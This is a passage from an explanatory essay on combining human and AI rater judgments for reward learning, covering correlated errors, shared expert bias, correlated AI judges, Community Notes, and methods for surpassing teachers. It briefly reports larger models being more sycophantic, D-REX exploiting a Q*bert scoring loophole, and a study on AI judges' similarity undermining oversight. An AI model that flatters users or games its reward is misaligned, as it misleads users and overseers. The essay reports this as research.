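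*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) presents the theorem behind the rule for two possible answers. Suppose 95% of people would say yes if antibiotics cured colds, and 65% would if they didn't. The raters know both percentages but not which case is real, so each predicts that between 65% and 95% of people will say yes. If antibiotics don't cure colds, the average prediction must be above the real figure of 65%, unless every rater is already certain of the truth.

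Real raters don't know such percentages, and the rule can fail if they misjudge one another. Suppose the raters who say no assume that most people know what they know, and predict that only 20% will say yes. The average prediction falls to 64%, just below the actual 65%, so the rule picks "yes". It can also fail if nobody is informed, or if people lie. Someone who wants an answer to win can predict that nobody else will choose it, which makes its share of the vote look surprisingly high.

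The number of possible predictions also grows quickly as raters rank more items. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) notes that the original method would require each person to give a probability for every possible order. Five chatbot answers, for example, can be ordered 120 ways. The paper therefore develops a version that uses partial rankings and predictions instead.

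For value learning, the larger problem is that the rule assumes one answer is correct. People may underestimate how many others would choose comfort care over chemotherapy. Comfort care would then be surprisingly popular, but this would show only that people misjudge one another's values.

### Labels from experts and crowds

Developers who train reward models often treat a degree as a substitute for a track record. In the MultiPref dataset, each pair of answers has two judgments from crowd workers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. Jha found disagreements between the two groups, but we can't tell from these who is right, so we can't use them to test whether a degree is a good substitute. The experts also disagreed with one another about as often as they did with the crowd workers.

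Researchers who train models on MultiPref tend to mix the expert and crowd verdicts. *ResponseRank* (2025) picks one of the four verdicts at random for each training pair and tests the reward model against the majority of all four. This is a reasonable way to imitate ordinary data collection, but a test against that majority can't show whether the experts or the crowd were right more often.

*RE-PO* (2025) ignores credentials and estimates each rater's reliability during training. It estimated that most raters were highly reliable and gave less weight to a sizeable minority. Two language models trained this way, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, beat models trained on the same data without reliability estimates. These gains, and those that Huang and colleagues got from Dawid and Skene's algorithm on the same dataset, are some evidence for weighting by estimated reliability, but not for weighting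 by academic degree. A language model judged the results, and language models have biases.

To compare experts with crowds, a developer could train one reward model on each group's verdicts, using equal numbers of comparisons, and test both on answers whose quality is known independently. But if an expert's verdict costs five times as much as a crowd member's, the fair comparison is with five crowd verdicts, either all on the same pair or one on each of five pairs.

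### How many anchor items a developer needs

The first table's trade-off between skill differences and length of record also applies to votes. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right 87% of the time, so a developer who knew their accuracies would do best to follow the first rater alone.

A developer who doesn't know them can test all three on anchor items and follow whoever scores highest, breaking ties at random.

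| Method | Chance of picking the best rater | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | | 86.8% |
| Highest score on 10 anchor items | 78% | 85.6% |
| Highest score on 20 anchor items | 90% | 88.1% |
| Known accuracies | 100% | 90% |

With ten anchor items, choosing the apparent expert is slightly worse than letting everyone vote, and with 20 it is slightly better. The developer may already have enough anchor items. For example, *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* describes an app that scores annotators on training images to give them daily rewards, and the developer can use the same scores to select or weight annotators.

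But 20 anchor items help only if they resemble the real questions. A test about inflation would have misjudged how well many of the European forecasters predicted growth. A doctor could score perfectly on 20 questions about heart disease and still prescribe antibiotics for colds. To catch that error, the developer needs an anchor item about colds whose answer comes from clinical trials rather than a vote among doctors.

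## What happens when the most expert raters share a bias?

An expert's mistakes do little harm if the other experts make different ones. But experts in a field tend to read the same textbooks and learn from the same teachers, so when one of them is wrong, many of the others may be wrong in the same way. Averaging their ratings can't remove a shared error, and giving experts extra weight increases its effect on the result.

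### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Suppose n raters make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of one rater's error. For independent raters it would be 1/n times. The panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller panel of independent raters, whose size is

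n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians credit this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook. It makes 25 raters with a ρ of 0.3 worth about three independent ones.

| Raters | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

However large the panel grows, it is never worth more than 1/ρ independent raters. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three independent raters is right 78% of the time, and one of 25 is right 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, the 25 do only about as well as the three. (The formula is exact for averages but approximate for votes.)

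The formula also leaves out any error that is the same on every question. If all raters score every answer ten points too high, ρ can be zero even though the average is ten points off.

### Why comparisons can't separate a shared bias from the aim

Suppose every rater judges answers by R + b, where R is what they are aiming for and b is a bias, such as a weakness for long answers. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to another are

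β(ΔR + Δb)

where ΔR and Δb are the differences between the two answers. Now imagine raters with no bias at all, whose aim really is R + b. Their log odds would be identical on every pair, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish the two groups. Nor does it help that raters differ in skill. A rater with a higher β only gives a more precise estimate of R + b. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem covers people who err in any way whatever, but here the ambiguity survives even though the learner has the right formula for random errors.

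The bias may be stronger in some raters than in others. If c is its strength in a given rater, the log odds become

βΔR + cΔb

Without the bias, every rater's row of log odds would be a multiple of every other's. The bias makes each row a mixture of two patterns. A learner with enough data can infer that two factors affect the ratings, but it can't tell which one is the aim and which is the bias.

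For example, suppose one chatbot answer advises a patient with ordinary back pain to stay active, and another advises an immediate scan. Guidelines advise against routine scans for such pain, so let the first answer be better by 1 (ΔR = 1). Suppose also that experts have picked up a habit of ordering tests, which favours the scan by 1.5 (Δb = −1.5). Novices have a β of 1 and lack this habit (c = 0), so their log odds of choosing the better answer are 1, and they choose it 73% of the time. Experts have a β of 3 and a c of 3, so their log odds are 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, and they choose it only 18% of the time.

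A learner could explain the same choices by supposing that the scan really is better, by 0.5. The experts would then be unbiased, since 3 × (−0.5) is also −1.5. The novices, perhaps because they don't know what a scan can find, would have a bias of 1.5 against scans, which brings their log odds from −0.5 to 1. This explanation fits every choice on every other pair equally well. So either the experts share a habit that the novices haven't acquired, or the experts know something that the novices don't. On most medical questions it would be sensible to assume that the experts know something, so a developer could easily assume it here too.

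### What weighting does with biased experts

On a question with the same gap of 1 but no bias, the experts are right 95% of the time and the novices 73%. Two experts agree with each other 91% of the time and two novices only 61%. On the back-pain question, two experts still agree 70% of the time, because they usually make the same mistake. A method that infers reliability from agreement will therefore give the experts more weight on both kinds of question. The three-rater formula, applied only to the experts' votes on back pain, would put their accuracy at 82%, when it is 18%.

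The table shows results for a panel of eight novices and three experts. Each rater's weight is the log odds that they are right on an ordinary question, which is 1 for a novice and 3 for an expert.

| Who decides | Right on ordinary questions | Right on the back-pain question |
|---|---|---|
| One novice | 73% | 73% |
| One expert | 95% | 18% |
| The panel, equal votes | 98.9% | 74% |
| The panel, weighted votes | 99.7% | 32% |

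Weighting raters by expertise gains less than one percentage point on ordinary questions and loses 42 points on questions about back pain. In this example, it helps overall only if the bias affects fewer than about 2% of questions.

Some learners try to improve on the experts by extrapolating the trend from novices to experts. Dividing a rater's log odds by β gives the gap in value that the rater appears to see, ΔR + (c/β)Δb. Extrapolating moves the estimate towards the true gap, ΔR, if c/β falls as raters become more skilled, and away from it if c/β rises.

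| Bias relative to skill (c/β) | Gap novices appear to see | Gap experts appear to see | Gap after one more equal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades: 1, then 0.5, then 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Grows: 0, then 1, then 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |

The true gap is 1 in both rows. When the bias shrinks, the extrapolation recovers the true gap exactly. When the bias grows, the extrapolated gap in favour of the scan is four times as large as the experts' gap, so the developer would have done better to copy the novices.

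Some biases shrink in more capable language models, while others grow. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight models as judges by adding harmless padding to answers. The measured bias towards padded answers fell from 0.547 for a small model to roughly 0.13 for a much stronger one. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite work by Perez and colleagues in which larger models tended to be more sycophantic, meaning they more often endorsed a user's stated beliefs. A developer who extrapolated the trend across model sizes would therefore reduce the padding bias but increase sycophancy.

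### Do trained people err together?

In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2%. Eleven people got it right, and 27 said 95%. Most of those who got it wrong had made the same mistake, taking a 5% false-positive rate to mean that a person who tests positive has a 95% chance of having the disease. Independent mistakes would have scattered the answers.

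Economists' forecasts also fail together. Prakash Loungani found that consensus forecasts predicted only two of 60 recessions in the 1990s a year in advance. This is weaker evidence of bias because recessions may be hard for anyone to predict, and forecasters who lack the same information will make the same error even if they share no bias.

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) tries to separate the errors experts share because some comparisons are hard from those they share because of common habits. Experts compared pairs of material structures, and the researchers counted a vote as an "error" if it went against a computed score. If two experts each vote against the score 20% of the time, independently of each other, they should disagree on 32% of comparisons. They'll disagree less than that if some comparisons are hard for everyone, so the researchers calculated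 the expected rate separately for comparisons of similar difficulty. Even then, 93.5% of expert pairs disagreed less often than predicted.

These experts evidently shared some criterion that the score lacked. It might have been a bias or knowledge of what makes a material useful. The test can't distinguish the two, for the same reason that a learner can't in the back-pain example. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, warns that uniform groups of experts may agree closely while amplifying a bias they share.

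### AI judges err together too

Developers often use language models as raters because they are cheaper than people. Panels of models from different companies are supposed to cancel out each model's quirks. Researchers can test this more easily with models than with people, since models will answer thousands of questions with known answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would produce a match a third of the time. The models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, against about 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company had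 more errors in common. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when different companies had built them.

So a better judge can be less biased and still add less to a panel. It makes fewer errors, but other good judges are likely to make the same ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. When nine models graded other models' free-text answers, each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. This effect remained after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy.

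*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer was correct if it matched the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by Kish's formula the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

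| | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the nine-model majority | 72.0% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% |
| Predicted accuracy if the nine had erred independently | about 94% |
| Items that all nine got wrong | 51 |
| Items that all nine would get wrong if independent | fewer than 1 |
| Accuracy when all nine agreed | 90.9% |

Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Kohli kept only the best model from each company, which reduced the panel from nine models to seven. The seven were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, slightly fewer than the nine had been, because the best models failed on the same items. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors. Dawid and Skene's algorithm scored 70.7%, lower than a simple majority vote, because it treats shared errors as signs of reliability.

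The panel was worth only 2.7 judges even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and only 2.0 on a set of preference comparisons with fixed correct answers. The low figures therefore don't seem to be due only to the ambiguity of many items, on which a model can depart from the human majority without being wrong.

The figures are similar for other panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label products for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so correlated judges can be worth combining, but a developer should be less confident in the result than if the 21 votes were independent.

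### Biases that come from working conditions and group membership

Raters can also share a bias because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may begin to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer immediate emotional validation. This effect would average out if each rater's state varied independently around a normal level, but not if most raters were under strain most of the time.

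Suppose rested raters choose a measured reply over a gushing one 73% of the time, and strained raters do so 27% of the time. If strained raters make three quarters of the comparisons, raters overall choose the measured reply only 38% of the time. Collecting more comparisons doesn't change this, even if each rater's strain is independent of the others'.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but they haven't measured the effect. It would be hard to measure with existing data, because preference datasets rarely record how long a rater had been working or what they had seen before. A developer who logged those details could give the same pairs to the same people at the start of a shift and again after several hours. This comparison would miss any bias the raters already had when the shift began.

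Group membership shows more clearly in raters' labels. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen et al., 2021) compared crowd workers' labels on the same Wikipedia comments. Native English speakers labeled 16.9% of comments toxic, compared with 11.8% for non-native speakers. Workers over 30 labeled 15.1% toxic, compared with 12.5% for younger workers.

The GroupAnno method gives each worker two error rates, one for toxic comments and one for harmless ones. It treats each rate as the sum of a general average, an adjustment for each group the worker belongs to, and a personal adjustment. It then alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the adjustments, as Dawid and Skene's algorithm does. The group adjustments help most with new workers, because they provide a first guess at those workers' errors. On a set of meeting transcripts with known labels, GroupAnno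 was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 81.4% for a similar method without group adjustments and 78.6% for a majority vote.

Liu and colleagues had no true labels for the Wikipedia comments, so they measured each group's bias against the majority. That comparison can't reveal an error that most workers share, and it doesn't show which group is mistaken. Native speakers may be oversensitive, or they may catch insults that other people miss. The groups may also disagree about what counts as toxic.

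A small number of busy raters can have the same effect as a biased group. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) found that in two of four crowd datasets, the workers who answered the most questions tended to be less accurate. Their method gave less weight to answers from workers who were more likely to answer a given question. With two labels per question, this raised the accuracy of majority voting on one dataset from 77% to 81%. But the same correction lowers accuracy if the busiest workers are the best ones, and a developer usually can't tell whether they are without knowing the right answers.

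### Anchor items and real outcomes

Anchor items are the most direct remedy. An expert who gets 18% of back-pain questions right has only about a 2% chance of getting at least five out of ten right, so a short test would expose the bias. But the developer has to include back-pain questions, and may have no reason to suspect a bias there. If a shared bias affects 5% of all questions, a random set of 20 anchor items has a 36% chance of including none of them.

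The answers in an anchor set must also come from outside the group being tested. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the verdicts of 13 AI judges had an average correlation of 0.49 on two datasets labelled by people and 0.71 on one labelled by GPT-4. The paper suggests that judges trained on similar scoring rules converge on similar scores. An anchor set written by one of these judges would mostly confirm the other judges' verdicts.

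Raters sometimes share an error because they have all misread the instructions. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) points out that combining the labels can then amplify the error. The paper proposes having crowd workers look for borderline examples before labelling starts, such as a picture of a wolf when the question is whether an image shows a dog. The person who commissioned the work labels some of these examples, which then become part of the instructions. This made workers' labels more accurate in the paper's experiments, but it can't correct a mistake that the person who wrote the instructions also makes.

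Measuring real outcomes avoids relying on anyone's opinion. Whether patients with back pain are walking comfortably after three months doesn't depend on what specialists think of scans. But outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, and simply recording them may not be enough. Most people with ordinary back pain improve with or without a scan, so a fair test needs comparable patients who didn't have one. Even a good trial will miss harms that nobody records, and it can't determine how much pain relief would make up for a day in hospital.

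When outcomes take too long to observe, a developer can check claims against documents. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies AI judges that accept the same false statements. Its method estimates when a panel's agreement is untrustworthy and checks those cases against outside evidence. This takes less work than checking every case, but it will miss any error that is also in the documents.

### Raters from different training traditions

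A developer can also recruit experts trained in different traditions. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 between raters from the same tradition and 0.1 between raters from different ones. Ten raters from one tradition then provide as much information as 1.8 independent raters, while five from each of two traditions provide as much as 2.9. The mixed panel costs about the same unless the second tradition is hard to recruit from. It also produces disagreements on the questions where a tradition may be wrong, though someone then has to settle them.

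The gain depends on how much the traditions differ. Among AI judges, coming from different companies is weak evidence of a difference. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so even an unlimited number of families would be worth only about three independent judges. The difference was even smaller in Kohli's panel, where the three most similar pairs of models all came from different companies. Human raters may be more varied. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth four to six independent raters on the same items, though this was a rough calculation that treated all people as interchangeable.

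Combining raters from different traditions cannot reveal an error that all the traditions share. For example, doctors trained on different continents may still have relied on the same flawed trial.

### Modelling the bias explicitly

Another approach is to include the bias in the statistical model. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI judges' scores reflect the true quality of an answer plus hidden factors, such as its length, that influence many judges at once. The method first separates links between particular judges from influences on the whole panel. One version then sorts the judges into three groups whose scores are independent once the hidden factors are taken into account, and examines how the three groups' scores vary together. Correlations between pairs of judges are consistent with many mixtures of quality and bias, but under the method's assumptions, three-way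 patterns can identify the separate factors.

The method still needs a rule for choosing which factor to treat as quality. By default, it uses the one that accounts for the most shared variation, which is reasonable if judges respond mainly to quality and only a little to length. But in a panel made up mostly of the back-pain experts, the strongest shared pattern would include their preference for scans. The alternative is to identify the quality factor with a small set of answers that people have rated, but this takes extra work, as anchor items do.

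Zhao and colleagues tested the approach with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. On two datasets about the safety of answers, a majority vote was right 70% of the time and Dawid and Skene's algorithm 55%. The three-group version of Zhao and colleagues' method scored 78% and 73%. On other datasets, the results depended on the version. On one set of human preferences, the three-group version scored 70% and a simpler one 54%, compared with 63% for a majority vote. When researchers added fake citations to answers, average scores moved by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, and the method reduced the shift to 0.23.

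Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, use a bias factor to decide when to stop asking for more opinions. Their system starts with one label and considers four possibilities, in which the label is right or wrong and a shared bias is present or absent. After each new review, it updates the probability of all four. The log odds that a reviewer approves the label are

w + d if the label is right, and −w + d if it is wrong

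where w is how well reviewers can tell right from wrong, and d is the push that the bias gives towards approval. Without the bias, d is zero. If d is exactly 2w when the bias is present, a wrong label with the bias has log odds of −w + 2w = w, the same as a right label without it. More reviews of the same kind can't tell these two cases apart.

Suppose w = 1, d = 2, and the prior probabilities are 60% that the label is right and 30% that the bias is present. Seven of ten reviewers then approve the label. A method that ignores the bias now gives a 99% probability that the label is right, while JABER gives 77%. If the label is wrong and the bias is present, further reviews will bring JABER's estimate to about 78% and leave it there, while the simpler method's estimate will approach 100%.

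JABER can respond by seeking a different kind of evidence. It can ask someone to label the item afresh, send it to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved, and it picks the option with the lowest expected cost, looking several steps ahead. In a test on 40 factual claims, Yang and colleagues gave the AI reviewers a background text that was sometimes misleading. JABER made no errors, while the version that ignored shared bias made one. A version that tracked the bias but not its connection to the label's correctness also made none, and its cost was only 2.7% higher. The test shows that the system works, but 40 claims are too few to show that it is much better than simpler ones.

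Another of their results is more worrying for anyone who relies on repeated review. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, follow-up judgments by language models supported correct initial choices 68.8% of the time and incorrect ones 68.5% of the time, so agreement was almost no evidence that the initial choice was correct.

Yang and colleagues assume that the developer can list the possible biases and estimate how strongly each affects reviewers. JABER can't account for a bias that isn't on the list. Errors in its estimates can also lead to poor decisions. In one medical test, it underestimated how accurate fresh labels would be and left every item unresolved, although asking for a new label would often have cost less.

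### Agreement between opposed groups

When a shared bias follows the lines of a known disagreement, a developer can look for answers that people on both sides support. Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts, does this on a large scale. Users write notes, and other users rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. In the version that X's researchers described in 2022, when the company was still called Twitter, the algorithm predicts each rating as

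μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a general average, i_u is how generously the user rates, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people of all viewpoints. The number f_u is the user's position on a scale of opinion, and f_n is the note's. When f_u and f_n have the same sign, the user is more likely to rate the note as helpful.

The algorithm starts with random values and adjusts them all together to make its predictions match the real ratings. It infers the scale of viewpoints from which users agree with each other, without anyone labeling them as left-wing or right-wing. The fit penalizes large values, five times as heavily for i_u and i_n as for f_u and f_n, so the algorithm attributes support to the note's general helpfulness only when a shared viewpoint can't explain it. X shows the note if i_n reaches 0.40.

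Suppose 90 users are at +1 on the scale and ten are at −1, μ is 0.2, and all users are equally generous. Everyone at +1 rates a partisan note helpful, and everyone at −1 rates it unhelpful. Leaving out the penalties, the values must satisfy

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

so f_n is 0.5 and i_n is 0.3, and the note stays hidden despite 90% support. A second note that 70% of each side finds helpful has an f_n of 0 and an i_n of 0.5, so X shows it. Counting votes would have ranked the notes the other way round.

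A developer could treat experts and novices as the two sides in the back-pain example. With the same μ and positions, advice to stay active would get an i_n of 0.26 and advice to have a scan would get 0.34. Both are below the 0.40 threshold, so the method would endorse neither. This is better than confidently endorsing the scan, but it leaves the patient without an answer. Similarly, most notes proposed on X never appear, and the rest appear only after they get enough ratings from both sides.

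The method also withholds a true statement if one side firmly denies it. And it can't detect a bias that both sides of the division it has found share. Left-wing and right-wing doctors may disagree about how to pay for health care but share a habit of prescribing antibiotics for colds, and their agreement would then raise the score of the wrong answer.

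## Can a system learn to do better than its best teacher?

If every rater shares an error, or no rater can check the work, collecting more ratings won't correct the system. A chatbot that gave better medical advice than any doctor would sometimes give answers that no doctor could assess. The developer could then rely only on how answers change with skill, from students to junior doctors to senior doctors, and hope that the system continues that pattern past the most senior doctor.

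There is also a less ambitious way to outperform one's teachers, which is to cancel out the mistakes that they don't have in common.

### Cancelling errors that differ between teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of online chess games. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The models learned to predict the next character in a game record, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program.

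A perfect imitator plays each move as often as its teachers did, so its expected result is the average of theirs. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't beat its best teacher. But a developer can lower the sampling temperature τ, which usually works by raising each move's probability to the power 1/τ and then rescaling. Suppose players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of four blunders 15% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model also plays the best move 40% of the time, but at 0.1 it does so more than 99.9% of the time, because a low temperature works like a majority vote among the teachers.

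At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the model trained on players rated up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500. The first model was therefore more than 400 points above the best player in its training data. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, presumably those in which a weak player might make a losing mistake.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its teachers' mistakes were too similar. In common positions, the moves in its data varied less than those in the weaker players' data, though they could measure this only for positions that many games had reached. Voting corrects mistakes only when they differ enough from player to player. If 60% of players make the same blunder and 40% find the best move, a model at a temperature of 0.1 will blunder 98% of the time.

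Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They simulated 100 writers who each knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the writers agreed on the truth more often than on any one falsehood. The researchers note that real non-experts often share misconceptions. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, for example if cardiologists write most of the text about chest pain. It may also combine two facts when no single writer knew both, such as where a person was born and who governs that town.

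All of this can produce a system better than any one teacher. But Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Following the direction from worse to better

To go further, a system has to learn what makes one attempt better than another. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, starts from demonstrations that somebody has ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward r to each state so that better demonstrations have higher totals, using

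P(j better than i) = exp(Σ r over j) / (exp(Σ r over i) + exp(Σ r over j))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to whole demonstrations. A second program then learns to maximise this reward. If the better drivers in a set of recordings get further before they crash, a reward for distance fits the ranking, and a program that maximises distance can get further than any of those drivers.

D-REX generates the ranking automatically. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, trained a program to imitate the demonstrator, then made it act at random some of the time. They assumed that more randomness meant worse play, ranked recordings of the program's play by how much randomness they had added, and gave this ranking to T-REX. The table compares Atari scores. The demonstrators were partly trained programs, and each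 method had its own set of demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
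| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

These scores are slightly inflated for both methods because they come from the best of three training runs. Still, T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, including two with simulated robots. T-REX also beat the best demonstration in five of eight games when crowd workers ranked the demonstrations, even though they ordered only 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game. In most tests on simulated robots, ranking a learner's attempts by when they were made worked about as well as ranking them by score.

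T-REX failed in Pong, where it learned to prefer long games to winning ones. In Q*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. This counts as a success because the evaluation used the game's score as the true objective, but a person who had demonstrated ordinary play might not have wanted the system to use the loophole.

### When extrapolation is guaranteed to work

Brown and colleagues prove that the system will beat its demonstrators on average if

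best possible return − demonstrators' return > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, γ is the discount factor, and ε_Φ measures how far the system's behaviour is from optimal. The left side is the teacher's room for improvement, so a poor teacher is easier to surpass than a good one. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the last term is 0.2. In a task with a longer horizon, where γ is 0.99, it is 2. A developer can't check this condition without knowing the true reward, and a system may succeed without meeting it.

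Rankings help by reducing ε. Brown and colleagues show that each random comparison halves the range of possible reward functions on average, so ten would remove 99.9% of that range. But D-REX's comparisons aren't random, because they only compare the demonstrator with noisier copies of the same demonstrator. Suppose a doctor always prescribes antibiotics for colds. Noisier copies would prescribe them less often, so D-REX would infer that antibiotics are good for colds. D-REX also assumes that more noise makes performance worse, which Pan and colleagues point out may not always hold in complex tasks.

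Beating the demonstrators is also a weaker result than finding the right objective. Kim and colleagues prove that fitting a reward to rankings can leave a fixed error on data where using feasible reward sets recovers the objective almost exactly.

### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

Language models can learn from the same kind of contrast. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference in quality between two answers can improve a model even if both are worse than its own. They trained models on pairs of answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

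Their simplest test measured an answer's quality by its number of bold headings. A model that normally wrote 5.9 headings wrote 4.4 after learning to imitate answers with three. After learning to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. The pairs had taught it to write more headings, but not how many.

They then tried to improve Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with 8 billion parameters that averaged 57.2 on 11 standard tests. For each prompt, they took one answer from a small model and another from an even smaller one, and always labelled the answer from the larger of the two as better. The figures in brackets are the teachers' own averages.

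| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Tülu's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B (57.5) | Qwen 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Llama 3B (55.5) | Llama 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Strong models' answers, ranked by GPT-4o | Lower-ranked answers | 63.0 |

The third row is the most striking because both teachers were much worse than the student, so imitation can't explain the gains. In an earlier test on a different 8-billion-parameter model, training it to imitate weaker models' answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while training it to prefer those answers to even weaker ones raised the score to 64.5. *Olmo 3* (2025) used delta learning to train a full open model. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that a model improved even from pairs in which both answers to a maths problem were wrong, so the useful difference between answers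 isn't only correctness.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. Let α be the alignment between a model's parameters and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. Training initially improves the student if

(α_strong − α_weak)(1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap

The overlap is large if the stronger teacher makes the same errors as the student and the weaker teacher doesn't. For a student who is right 80% of the time and teachers who are right 70% and 60% of the time, the left side is about 0.10. In a model with thousands of parameters, unrelated errors hardly overlap, so the right side is close to zero and the student improves.

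If the stronger teacher's errors all point the same way as the student's, and the weaker teacher's are unrelated, the right side of the formula is about 0.38 and the student gets worse. Delta learning therefore strengthens a bias that grows with expertise and weakens one that shrinks with it, as extrapolating from novices to experts did in the back-pain example.

Style can mislead the student in the same way, and more data from the same two teachers doesn't help. Suppose the larger teacher uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A student that looks only for bullet points can then pick the preferred answer 70% of the time, according to a formula that Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) derive in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

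They found such shortcuts in practice. In one pair of Qwen models, the larger model's answer was longer 82% of the time. In another pair, formatting alone distinguished the two models' answers to maths problems almost perfectly. A model with 1 billion parameters gained 4.8 points from data that many models had written and a model judge had ranked, but lost 0.1 points on average with data from single pairs. Data drawn from nine models without a judge did better than data from single pairs for three of the four models tested, but still worse than judged data.

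These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose best single pair matched judged data for two students. The teachers, students and prompts all differed, so it is hard to say which result is typical. A developer who wants to use differences in skill should probably use many teachers at each level, so that only skill differs consistently between levels.

### Sandwiching and weak-to-strong generalisation

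Somebody has to know the right answers to tell whether a system has surpassed its supervisors. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to meet this requirement, which researchers call sandwiching. The developer picks a task on which the system is potentially better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts supervise the system without help from the experts, who check the result only at the end. The gap between the two groups stands in for the future gap between all people and a more capable system.

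Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version in 2022. Non-experts answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had without it. This is encouraging evidence that people can get good answers from a system they can't fully check. But the participants didn't train the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the model would have learned from them.

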